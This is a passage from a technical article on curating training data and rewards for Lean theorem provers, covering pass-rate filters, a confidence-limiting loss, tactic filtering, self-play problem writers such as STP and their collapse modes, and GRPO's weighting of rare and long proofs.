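| 75% | 115,000 | 59.8% |
| No limit | 200,000 (a sample) | 59.2% |

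A limit of 50% did best, but its lead over no limit was about three of miniF2F's 244 test problems. The model's score before reinforcement learning, 57.6%, had an uncertainty of 0.7 points. The strictest limit did worst, but it also left the fewest statements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of quantity. These results give little reason to prefer 50% over 75%, and some reason not to go as low as 25%.

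Even with the 50% limit, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Pass@32 rose from 57.5% to 60.5%, but pass@3200 rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, a gain of one problem. The model also began overusing `try`, a command that attempts a tactic and carries on if it fails. Its use rose from 1.5 to about five times per proof. A filter on pass rates can't prevent this, because it selects statements regardless of how the model proves them.

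### A loss that stops at confidence

A threshold treats a statement with a 49% pass rate very differently from one at 51%. A smoother option is to change the loss so that a statement counts for less as the model gets better at proving it.

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the training answer. This keeps rewarding higher confidence even when p is already close to 1. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, replaced it with

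$$\ell_N = -\log\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

The expression inside the logarithm is the chance of at least one success in N attempts, so the model trains for the way people will use it. With N = 1 this is the ordinary loss. For larger N, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

$$F(N,p) = \frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

The numerator is the chance that exactly one of N attempts succeeds, and the denominator is the chance that at least one does, so F is the probability that exactly one attempt succeeds given that at least one does. With four attempts, F is 0.91 for the hard statements in the example, 0.43 for the medium ones and 0.0009 for the easy ones. A success on an easy statement nearly always comes with others, so extra confidence adds almost nothing. As a rule of thumb, an example contributes little once p is well above 1/N. With N = 16 this applies to the medium statements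 too, which is why the hard ones account for 98% of the signal in the last row of the table.

Chen and colleagues designed this loss after seeing ordinary training damage pass@N. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer competition problems directly, without written reasoning. Over four passes through the data, pass@1 rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, while the share of problems solved in 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%. The model had become very confident, often in wrong answers, so extra attempts kept repeating them. They then measured how further training on problems of each difficulty would affect the test loss for pass@256. Early in the first pass, problems of every difficulty improved the loss, but near its end the easiest ones made it worse. Easy examples became harmful once the model had learned from them, which supports using a weight that changes during training.

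For Lean, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes one tactic at a time. Applying the loss to whole proofs raised its miniF2F score from 37.4% to 38.7%. They then applied the loss to each tactic separately, using a setting called N_eff, which is roughly the number of tactics the model keeps as candidates at each step. After one round of expert iteration, they tested the models on 2,000 theorems from mathlib.

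| N_eff | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary loss) | 40.3% | 52.65% | 58.55% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 53.05% | 59.45% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 53.25% | 59.5% |
| 16 | 39.05% | 52.8% | 60.05% |
| 32 | 37.05% | 52.2% | 59.15% |

With 4,000 attempts, the best setting proved 30 more theorems than the ordinary loss, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. With 16 attempts, the same setting was 1.25 points worse. A setting of 4 beat the ordinary loss in all three columns, by half a point to a point. These differences are small and have no error bars. Before expert iteration, the best gain at 4,000 attempts was about one point. Chen and colleagues suggest that it grew because the proofs added in that round were mostly of theorems the model could already prove easily. On miniF2F before expert iteration, a setting of 8 did best, at 39.5%, and a setting of 16 scored slightly below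 the ordinary loss.

Pooling attempts by models trained with each of the five settings produced a much larger gain. Before expert iteration, the pooled models proved 62.2% of the mathlib theorems, while the ordinary model proved 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. The models trained with each setting evidently prove some theorems that the others miss.

Limiting confidence at every step can make long proofs harder to find. If the model gives each correct tactic a probability of about 1/N_eff, a proof of k steps takes on the order of

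$$N_{\text{eff}}^{\,k}$$

attempts. With 4,000 attempts, that allows proofs of about six steps at a setting of 4, and about three at a setting of 16. This is a crude estimate, since a model can remain confident about some steps, but it suggests that a high setting suits short proofs with a surprising step. The training proofs in this experiment had a median length of two tactics. A prover that has to write 60 routine steps in a row needs to be very sure of each one.

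It also matters whether p is the probability of one proof or the pass rate of the whole statement. The table at the start of this section uses the pass rate. If p were calculated for each proof separately, F would hardly reduce the weight of the easy statements, because each has eight different proofs with an average probability of 12%, and F(4, 0.12) is 0.82. Chen and colleagues faced the same issue in a later experiment with written reasoning, where many chains of reasoning lead to one answer. They estimated the chance of a correct answer from 64 samples, and for N = 64 they skipped any problem whose success rate was above 10%. This turns the loss back into a threshold, whose position depends on the planned number of attempts.

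### Filtering single tactics

A proof of a hard theorem can contain many trivial steps. Weighting whole proofs gives those steps the same extra weight as the one that mattered. BFS-Prover-V2, the system in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, filters tactics instead. It keeps a tactic a, used in proof state s, only if

$$\ell_{\text{low}} < -\log p(a \mid s) < \ell_{\text{high}}$$

The lower limit removes tactics the model was already almost certain to choose, such as routine simplification. The upper limit removes those it gave very low probability. Xin, Zheng and colleagues examined some of these low-probability tactics and found that many were poor choices, such as a powerful tactic with a long list of unnecessary arguments where a simple tactic would do. Because the filter uses the current model's probabilities, a tactic kept in one round may be removed as too easy in the next.

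The lower limit is easier to justify than the upper one, because an improbable tactic in an accepted proof may be clumsy or may be the idea that solved the problem. The `nlinarith` call that proved the 1964 olympiad inequality needed hints that don't appear in the statement, and a model that seldom writes such hints would assign that call a low probability. Testing whether Lean still accepts the proof with a simpler tactic in its place would separate the two cases better than probability alone, but it would require more checking.

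BFS-Prover-V2 also filters tactics more strictly whenever its progress stalls. The current model first proves all the old problems again, often with shorter and more direct proofs. The team then discards a much larger share of the tactics and trains a fresh copy of the base model on the rest. The new model's miniF2F score drops at first, then passes the old peak over the next rounds of expert iteration. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 82.4%, compared with 73.0% for the first BFS-Prover, but it also trained on about three times as many statements. The team did not publish a run without the tactic filter, so the filter's share of that gain is unknown.

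### The case for keeping easy problems

Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that removing easy problems from training makes models wordy, because the remaining problems need long reasoning and the model learns to associate length with reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and removed only the problems that it solved in all 16 trial attempts. They kept the problems it never solved and deliberately included a high proportion of moderately easy ones.

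At the start, more than 15% of the model's answers were cut off at the limit of about 16,000 tokens. During the first stage of training, its answers became shorter, while its accuracy within that limit on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from about 33% to 70%. After a second stage, it matched the original model's accuracy with solutions almost half as long.

The token limit probably explains part of this, because an answer that is cut off gets no reward, which favours shorter answers whatever the mix of problems. In the second stage, Bounhar and colleagues themselves dropped the difficulty levels at which the model already succeeded at least 75% of the time, along with all questions that asked for a proof. The result also concerns the length of written reasoning, and is weak evidence of how many tactics a formal proof needs. It could still matter for provers that reason at length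 before writing Lean, since a model that uses all its tokens on reasoning never writes the proof. Nobody seems to have tested this in Lean, but the result is a good reason to keep some statements with pass rates of, say, 60% to 90%.

Leang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythagoras-Prover on about 262,000 easy examples, then 240,000 medium ones, then 339,000 hard ones, all with proofs that Lean had accepted. Fine-tuning alone brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 79.1% on miniF2F at pass@32 and the 32-billion-parameter model to 84.0%. These scores are strong for the models' sizes, but without a run on the same examples in random order, they are not evidence that the order helped. The hard stage excluded proofs longer than 8,192 tokens, so it contained hard statements but no very long proofs.

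Leang and colleagues combined original competition problems they had set aside for reinforcement learning with problems from two other sources. They kept only the problems that the model solved in one to five of eight attempts. They report only modest gains. They interpret this as a sign that the fine-tuning data was good, because the model had already learned so much from it that reinforcement learning had little left to improve.

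That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' later gains. The models then trained on their own proofs of about two million new variants of the training statements, and their scores rose to 86.1% and 89.8%. Some of that increase may come from the reinforcement learning, whose effect Leang and colleagues did not measure separately, but the models clearly had room to improve. Elsewhere they offer a second explanation, that a reward of 1 or 0 gives the model too little to learn from when there are many different valid proofs. This fits the later gains better. Their filter may also have removed many of the most useful problems by chance.

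### What strict filters cost

The number of successes in eight attempts is a poor estimate of a statement's true pass rate. The next table shows how often a statement would pass the filter of one to five successes in eight attempts, and how often it would pass a filter of one to 20 successes in 32 attempts.

| True pass rate | Kept after 8 attempts | Kept after 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
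| 75% | 32% | 8% |

With eight attempts per statement, the filter is about as likely to keep an easy statement that the model proves 75% of the time as a hard one that it proves 5% of the time. Separating them well takes more attempts and four times the compute. One way to save compute is to make eight attempts at every statement, then continue only with those whose number of successes was zero or close to the upper limit.

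Pass rates also depend on how a problem is formalized and how many tokens the model may use, not just on mathematical difficulty. The Goedel-Prover team translated each problem into Lean in two styles. One problem asks for the value of a that makes a certain function even. Their prover solved one translation in 14 of 16 attempts and the other in none, because the other defined its own term for "even". A pass-rate filter would discard the first translation as too easy and the second as too hard. Bounhar and colleagues found that their model could solve many problems with a limit of 42,000 tokens that it never solved with 16,000.

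Strict filters can also leave very little data. Goedel-Prover sampled 508,000 problems that it had already proved, and only about 30,000 had a pass rate of 25% or less, so a filter at that level would discard about 94% of the solved problems. Training on the rest for several passes risks memorisation, and any errors in the remaining statements have more influence on the model.

The last drawback is forgetting, which depends on where each round of training starts. If a round continues from the current model, that model has already learned from the easy statements the filter drops, and the risk is that the skill fades. If each round restarts from the base model, as in Goedel-Prover, the new model never sees the easy proofs, even though the filter judged them too easy for an earlier model. This may partly explain BFS-Prover-V2's temporary drop in performance after each restart. Tong and colleagues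 similarly found that when they concentrated on difficult problems, they still needed at least one generated solution for each easy problem, even though the training data already included a human-written one.

### Which rule to use

Removing exact duplicates and limiting the number of proofs per statement make sense in almost any run, since both take little compute and carry little risk. One proof per statement is enough when there are hundreds of thousands of solved statements. If there are only a few thousand, it is better to keep all the different proofs and weight them by $1/d$ or $1/\sqrt{d}$. Spare compute is then best used for more attempts at the hard statements.

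If each round restarts from a base model, easy statements should stay in the data with one proof each. If training continues from an already strong model, the run can drop statements the model always proves and try a maximum pass rate between 50% and 75%, measured over at least 16 attempts. It should retest the dropped statements every few rounds and restore any the model has started to fail. If written reasoning keeps hitting the output limit, a higher maximum pass rate is safer.

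The confidence-limiting loss is most useful when people will run the finished prover thousands of times on each theorem. A mild setting such as N_eff = 4 is a sensible first try, and the value should probably not be much higher for a prover meant for long proofs. If users will make only a few attempts per theorem, the ordinary loss does about as well. For provers that work tactic by tactic, it is also reasonable to drop steps to which the model already assigns high probability, but steps with low probability are worth checking before anyone removes them.

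All of these rules work best when the model solves many of the statements on some attempts but not others. Bounhar and colleagues found relatively few such problems for their model, which solved most problems either always or never. Reweighting the accepted proofs can then do little, and the run needs either many more attempts at the unsolved statements or new statements of intermediate difficulty.

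## Generating practice problems that are neither trivial nor contrived

When a prover always or never solves most of its training statements, further training requires new problems, which a language model can write. In *self-play*, a problem writer proposes formal statements, the prover attempts them, and both learn from the results. The writer's reward is usually a function of the prover's pass rate.

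Suppose the writer can produce four kinds of statement.

| Statement | Pass rate | Reward for provable problems | Reward for rarely proved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0 = x | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| A lemma that would help with an unsolved theorem | 11% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Ten unrelated easy facts joined by "and" | 11% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| A false statement | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the pass rate s, the problem writer gets the most reward for trivial problems such as x + 0 = x. If the reward is 1 − s for any problem that the prover solves at least once, trivial problems get almost none, but ten unrelated facts joined with "and" can get as much as a useful lemma. If the prover gets each fact right 80% of the time, it proves all ten in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. Joining facts takes no insight, so the writer will probably learn to do it long before it learns to find useful lemmas.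 Joining statements with "or" can also lower the pass rate. If only one of eight clauses is provable and the prover picks a clause at random, it succeeds at most one time in eight.

The number of attempts also affects how hard the problems get. With k attempts at a problem whose true pass rate is p, the second reward averages

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^k$$

because the writer gets nothing when every attempt fails. This is highest at a pass rate of about 26% with eight attempts and 11% with 32. Spending more compute on each problem therefore pushes the writer towards harder ones.

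Minimo, an early system of this kind, started from axioms alone and learned to pose challenging problems for itself (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). Chen and Li note in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) that Minimo's problems tended to get longer and more complicated instead of deeper.

### How STP selects problems

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP* (short for Self-play Theorem Prover), used one model as both writer and prover. Each round went as follows.

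1. The model reads a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma from that proof, and writes a related statement. The run keeps no more new statements than there are unproved ones in the dataset, so the new ones get at most half of the attempts.
2. The model attempts every new statement and every unproved one 32 times, and Lean checks the results.
3. The writer's training set starts with the new statements whose pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4, provided that their proofs use the given lemma.
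4. For each of these, the code divides the length of the shortest accepted proof by the length of the statement. It drops the fifth with the lowest ratio.
5. It reweights the rest so that their topics resemble those of the unproved statements.
6. The prover trains on accepted proofs from the last three rounds, but only for statements with a pass rate below 1/2.

The pass-rate limit is fairly reliable at this number of attempts. A statement that the model proves half the time has about a 0.4% chance of being classified as hard. A statement that it proves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of qualifying, since a single success is enough.

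The length ratio is meant to catch artificially hard problems with complicated goals. It should catch goals padded with "or", because the extra clauses lengthen the statement while the proof needs to establish only one of them. It works less well on goals padded with "and", which lengthens both the statement and the proof. It can also remove a good problem that has a one-line proof. And because it always removes a fifth of the problems, it leaves many contrived ones in a batch where most are contrived.

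Dong and Ma added the reweighting after early runs in which the writer produced mostly algebra, even when it started from number theory. The reweighting assigns each unproved statement's weight to the most similar new problem, judged by the model's internal representations. Suppose 30 of 100 unproved statements concern number theory, but only five of the 100 selected problems do. Reweighting would ideally raise number theory's share from 5% to 30%. Dong and Ma also limit the weight of any one problem to keep training stable, which would hold the share to 20% in this example. Because the model relied too much on a few lemmas, such as the fact that squares are nonnegative, they also allowed no lemma to appear in more than a tenth of the prompts.

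### How the prover's weights combine

Each accepted proof of a statement that passes the cutoff gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{c}\,\gamma^{L}\beta^{T}$$

where c is the number of accepted proofs of the same statement, L is the proof's length and T is the time Lean takes to check it. The length discount γ is e^(−0.001), and β is e^(−0.01). Dong and Ma introduced β, which they used only with Lean, because in early runs checking took twice as long as writing the proofs.

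In the example below, the model attempts each of three statements 32 times. It finds 28 proofs of the first, 12 of the second and one of the third. The example measures length in tokens and time in seconds, and assumes that checking takes two seconds for the 100-token proofs and 60 for the long one. Each row adds one rule to those above it.

| Rule | 28 proofs, 50 tokens each | 12 proofs, 100 tokens each | One proof, 900 tokens |
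|---|---|---|---|
| Count every accepted proof | 68% | 29% | 2% |
| Drop statements with a pass rate of 1/2 or more | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Divide by the number of proofs | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Apply the length discount | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| Apply the time discount | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The inverse count raises the long proof's share from 8% to 50%, and the two discounts then reduce it to 20%. The length discount is meant to favour simpler proofs. Between two proofs of the same statement, its effect is mild, giving a 100-token proof 1.2 times the weight of a 300-token one. But it also penalises a statement whose only known proof is long. Dividing each proof's discount by the sum of the discounts for all proofs of the same statement would keep the preference for simple proofs and give every statement the same total weight.

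These shares treat each proof as one unit. If the training code adds up the loss over every token instead of averaging it within a proof, long proofs start with an advantage. Their influence is then proportional to

$$L\,e^{-0.001L}$$

before the time discount, and this keeps growing until L reaches 1,000, close to STP's limit of 1,024 tokens. The 900-token proof would have more influence than the 12 short ones together, even after both discounts.

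### What STP achieved

In the main experiment, Dong and Ma ran 48 rounds in Lean, starting from a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The model wrote 3.6 million problems and 241 million proofs. Over the whole run it proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements translated into Lean, while Wu and colleagues' expert iteration had proved 13.2% (Dong and Ma give 13.1% in the published version). The two systems used different models, search methods and amounts of compute. STP also clearly outperformed expert iteration in a fairer comparison, where both started from the same model and made the same number of attempts per round.

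Even a perfect prover would not reach 100%, because many of the translated statements are false. Dong and Ma examined 20 statements that STP had failed to prove and found that only seven were provable. From this they estimate that the highest possible score is between 38.7% and 68.5%.

Finally, they retrained the base model on proofs of every statement with a pass rate of at most 1/4, using at most 16 proofs per statement. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the retrained model proved 65.0% of miniF2F, compared with 54.9% for the version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. On ProofNet, the scores were 23.9% and 22.0%. Some of the miniF2F gain came from adding the benchmarks' validation problems to the self-play data, since a run without them reached 61.1%. Later provers have far surpassed these scores.

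Dong and Ma credit the improvement mainly to the steady supply of solvable problems. Their evidence comes from a separate run in Isabelle. When the model had proved 11.4% of the translated dataset, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 unproved statements were correct, so expert iteration had almost nothing new to learn from. Those 131 proofs cover at most 0.17% of the unproved statements, while the model proved at least 47% of the problems it had written.

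A second ablation left the proofs of the generated problems out of the final retraining, to test whether they add anything useful to LeanWorkbook. The miniF2F score at 128 attempts fell from 61.2% to 58.3%, and the ProofNet score from 19.5% to 17.4%, so the proofs are useful as training data in themselves. Neither ablation removed the length ratio, the topic reweighting or the discounts, so how much each contributes is unknown.

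Some of the generated problems were unnatural, including one of the three examples that Dong and Ma chose by hand from the last round. It starts from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and the task is to prove that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the bound is needlessly loose. Dong and Ma call the problem unusual but suggest that it may help the model connect algebra with number theory.

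### A problem writer that collapses

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* and saw the writer collapse. They used DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 3,323 fixed theorems, with eight attempts at each theorem per round. Unlike STP's writer, theirs starts from a theorem the prover has not yet solved and generates a simpler one intended to help solve it. The writer's reward is the product of two scores.

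The difficulty score is 1 − s, or zero if the prover never solved the problem or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. The other score comes from a *Guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that rates each problem as follows:

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr)$$

Relevance to the unsolved theorem is scored from 0 to 5, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, as when the conclusion joins several unrelated clauses with "or", the whole score is zero.

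When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the share of problems with an "or" in the conclusion rose from under 10% to over 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the dataset. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the dataset. Without it, the prover had more solvable problems to train on but solved fewer of the original theorems. For one theorem about the sides of a triangle, the guided writer produced a version that assumes an order for the side lengths, which a proof by cases needs, while the unguided writer produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

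The sharp change came only after about four million proof attempts, so a shorter run could have missed it. It also came after the Guide's rubric was in place for the main run. Bailey and colleagues had built that rubric by reading problems from a long test run and penalising the flaws they noticed. The Guide therefore blocks the tricks they knew, and a problem writer might find others. Under the formula, a trivial and irrelevant statement still scores 3 out of 8 if it is short and clean, so the Guide penalises complexity more severely than irrelevance.

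They compared several versions of the system by fitting a curve to each run and estimating the share of theorems it would eventually solve.

| Problem writer | Result |
|---|---|
| Sees an unsolved theorem, learns, has a Guide | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| Sees an unsolved theorem, learns, has no Guide | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Sees an unsolved theorem, never learns | Worse than learning without a Guide, better than no self-play |
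| Sees no theorem, learns, has no Guide | No better than no self-play |

The Guide clearly prevented the collapse, but it raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the estimates vary by about 1.1. Showing the writer an unsolved theorem made a larger difference. Without one, the writer produced plenty of difficult problems that didn't help the prover with the theorems in the dataset. Freezing the writer also prevented collapse, but the prover could soon solve everything the frozen writer produced, and the frozen writer was less useful than even a trained one that eventually collapsed.

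The full system had a 7% higher estimated ceiling than the best run without self-play. It also solved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the other run never solved. The second figure overstates the advantage of self-play, because the other run scores zero on those theorems by definition and had made only four million attempts, compared with eight million for self-play.

The writer also depends on the prover making varied attempts. When Bailey and colleagues trained the prover with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, it soon gave nearly the same answer on every attempt at a problem. Most pass rates moved to 0 or 1, where the writer gets no reward, and self-play then added almost no improvement. They avoided this by training only on accepted proofs of statements with a pass rate of at most 1/2, much as STP does.

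### Filtering problems or changing the reward

Rewarding the problem writer for a pass rate near one half, instead of a low one, still leaves it an incentive to exploit the reward. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that such a reward often leads the problem writer to produce ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, and adds a filter that withholds the reward for those tasks.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that filtering the generated problems matters more than the choice of reward. Their model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations tested. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested.

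In Lean, the filter is partly redundant, because the checker prevents a false statement from earning a reward through a mistaken proof. Pu and colleagues similarly found that, in a small artificial language whose programs always have one definite output, a prover-like model that learned from true answers did not collapse without the filter, although it did not clearly improve either. But such a filter would not have rejected the writer's "or" statements in Bailey and colleagues' experiment, which were well-formed and provable. A filter for Lean has to test whether a problem is worth proving, which requires something like the Guide or STP's length ratio.

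### Rewarding usefulness leads to copying

Two problems with the same pass rate can teach a prover very different amounts. The most direct way to measure the difference is to train a copy of the prover on each set of problems and test it, but this is expensive. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses an estimate based on gradients, which show how training on a proof would change the model's parameters. The writer starts from a *seed*, a theorem that the prover has already solved, and its basic reward is

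$$\cos(g_{\text{new}}, g_{\text{seed}})$$

where the two gradients come from proofs of the new problem and of the seed. The reward is close to 1 if training on the new problem would change the model in nearly the same direction as training on the seed.

The easiest way to get a high score is to copy the seed. By round 75, up to 96% of the eligible problems were near-copies of their seeds. In an audit at round 39, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names. In the same set-up, rewarding difficulty alone produced almost no copies. Bailey and colleagues' writer would have gained little by copying, because its seed was a theorem the prover had not solved, so a copy would probably have a pass rate of zero.

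*CompassPlay* curbed near-copying by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J measures how much the new problem's wording overlaps with the seed's. A copy with an alignment of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 gets 0.095, while a new problem with an alignment of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.18. The share of near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 on.

| Reward for the writer | Average lead over the difficulty reward, in theorems solved |
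|---|---|
| Alignment only | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | −7.9 |
| Alignment × novelty | +13.6 |

These leads are small for a set of 3,323 theorems and come from one run per method. After 150 rounds, the run with the combined reward had solved 2,031 theorems and the run with the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. The combined-reward run reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. That saving looks larger than the lead in theorems, but a small lead can produce a large saving when progress is slow.

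The results were stronger in a coding experiment, where the gradients came from 32 mathematics problems hidden from the writer. Alignment alone, with no novelty term, beat the difficulty reward by an average of 1.5 points on coding tests and 2.7 on mathematics tests over three runs. For a Lean prover, it may therefore be safer to measure usefulness against theorems hidden from the writer.

### When self-play keeps growing

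Chen and Li analyse self-play as a walk through a graph of theorems. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the given type has similar success rates on both. Training starts from theorems with known proofs. In each round, the problem writer moves from known theorems to random neighbours, the prover keeps those it can prove, and training makes the prover reliable on all but a small share ε of them.

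Whether this grows quickly depends on how well the graph is connected. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that, for any finite set of theorems, at least 1/κ of the connections from its members lead outside the set. The number of theorems the prover can prove then grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t}$$

after t rounds, as long as ε is below 1/(2κ²). For example, κ is 2 if the graph is an endless tree in which every theorem has four neighbours. With ε = 0.05, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds. If ε is above 0.125, the guarantee disappears.

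Now suppose the theorems form a line, each connected only to the ones before and after it. A set of 1,000 consecutive theorems has just two connections leading out, so each round can add at most two theorems. No constant κ works for all such sets, and growth is linear at best. A writer that keeps making small changes to one family of problems could be in this position.

The assumption about neighbours is strong, because a small change to a theorem can make it much harder. For a real prover, nobody knows how well the graph is connected. The result also counts all theorems equally, so a prover could satisfy it by learning endless variations on the same arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose a measure of diversity for a set of training problems:

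$$\mathrm{Div}_\tau(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \frac{\left[(\mu^\top P^\tau)(x)\right]^2}{\pi(x)}}$$

Here μ gives the share of training spent on each theorem, and P describes one step of a random walk between neighbours. After τ steps from a theorem drawn from μ, the walk is at x with probability (μᵀP^τ)(x), and π(x) is the long-run share of time it spends at x. For a finite graph, the measure is at most 1, and it equals 1 when the walk's distribution after τ steps matches π.

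Suppose the graph has two equal clusters of 50 theorems, and one step spreads the walk evenly within a cluster but almost never leaves it. Ten training problems then have a diversity of about 0.5 if they all come from one cluster, and about 1 if five come from each. Chen and Li prove that higher diversity guarantees that more theorems lie within τ steps of something the prover can already prove.

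They use the measure to design a better writer, which chooses among a theorem's neighbours to make the next problems as diverse as possible. In one family of graphs, each theorem belongs to a dense cluster and has one neighbour in each of several other clusters. With 1,000 theorems per cluster and links to five others, a random walk leaves its cluster in only 0.5% of steps, while the improved writer leaves in roughly five steps out of six.

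Computing the measure exactly requires knowing each theorem's neighbours, so Chen and Li show how a model could learn the necessary similarities from pairs of nearby theorems. STP's topic reweighting already does something similar with the prover's internal representations, but it pulls the problems towards a fixed set of unproved statements instead of spreading them over the whole graph. That difference matters because the whole graph also contains endless contrived theorems. A writer could cover it evenly and still write mostly problems that nobody needs solved, much like the writer that Bailey and colleagues trained without showing it an unsolved theorem.

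## What group-relative optimisation does to rare and long proofs

Even when the training statements are well chosen, the model can learn little from the hardest ones, because each may yield a single accepted proof among dozens of rejected ones. Under GRPO, how much the model learns from that proof depends on how many other attempts in its group succeeded.

### Hard and easy statements get the same push

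Suppose the model attempts each statement eight times. The last two columns give the size of the resulting update, first for GRPO and then for a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Accepted proofs | Advantage of each accepted proof | Advantage of each rejected proof | Update, GRPO | Update, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none accepted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
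| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none rejected | 0 | 0 |

If the model proves a statement in only one of eight attempts, that success gets seven times the advantage of each success on a statement proved in seven of eight. But the easier statement has seven successes, so the two statements' successes have the same total advantage, as in the earlier example of 100 statements.

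Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for a group with k accepted proofs out of G is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in which the model's parameters would move to make the accepted proofs more probable, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the rejected ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The formula applies to GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0 and a loss based on the probability of the whole proof, before clipping or the KL term has any effect. The factor in front is equal for the hard and the easy statement, but the difference between the two directions can vary between statements.

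Hard statements still get smaller updates, because many of their groups contain no successful proof. With groups of eight, a statement that the model proves 5% of the time gets an average update about a quarter as large as one it proves 50% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that the harder statement needs groups of 69 to get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give it, while the easier one needs groups of 11.

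Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), leaves the division out. *DisCO* (2025) shows that Dr. GRPO still weights questions unequally, by p(1 − p), where p is the question's pass rate. In the table, a statement with one success in eight gets 66% of the largest possible update under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. With one success in 32, the figures are 35% and 12%.

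Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step Liu and colleagues removed in Dr. GRPO, is useful for learning from rare successes. When Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems, each represented only by a success probability, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. The division gives the same boost to statements the prover has nearly mastered, but an upper limit on pass rates can filter those out.

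In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice for their Lean prover. They dropped GRPO's group normalisation and trained only on statements with a pass rate above zero and at most 75%. They cite length bias as their reason, but Liu and colleagues attribute that bias to a different step, dividing by the length of each response.

### How averaging the loss treats long proofs

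Standard GRPO gives each proof a single advantage but computes the loss for each token. It averages these losses over the tokens in each proof, then averages the results over the proofs in the group. Each token therefore has a weight of 1/100 within a 100-token proof and 1/400 within a 400-token proof. If the two proofs have equal advantages, a token in the shorter one counts four times as much.

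Averaging over a proof's tokens strengthens the push towards short accepted proofs and weakens the per-token penalty on long rejected ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained this way learns to give short correct answers and long incorrect ones. Averaging gives every proof the same total weight, but the gradient of the success rate depends on the log-probability of the whole proof, which is a sum over tokens. Relative to that gradient, averaging shrinks the contribution of a 400-token proof by a factor of four compared with a 100-token one.

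Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with checkable answers. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, at similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from each. Liu and colleagues also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives. All five divided by response length, although PPO's published objective doesn't.

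*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same bias but reports only a minor effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses. How much the bias matters in practice therefore probably depends on the rest of the training set-up.

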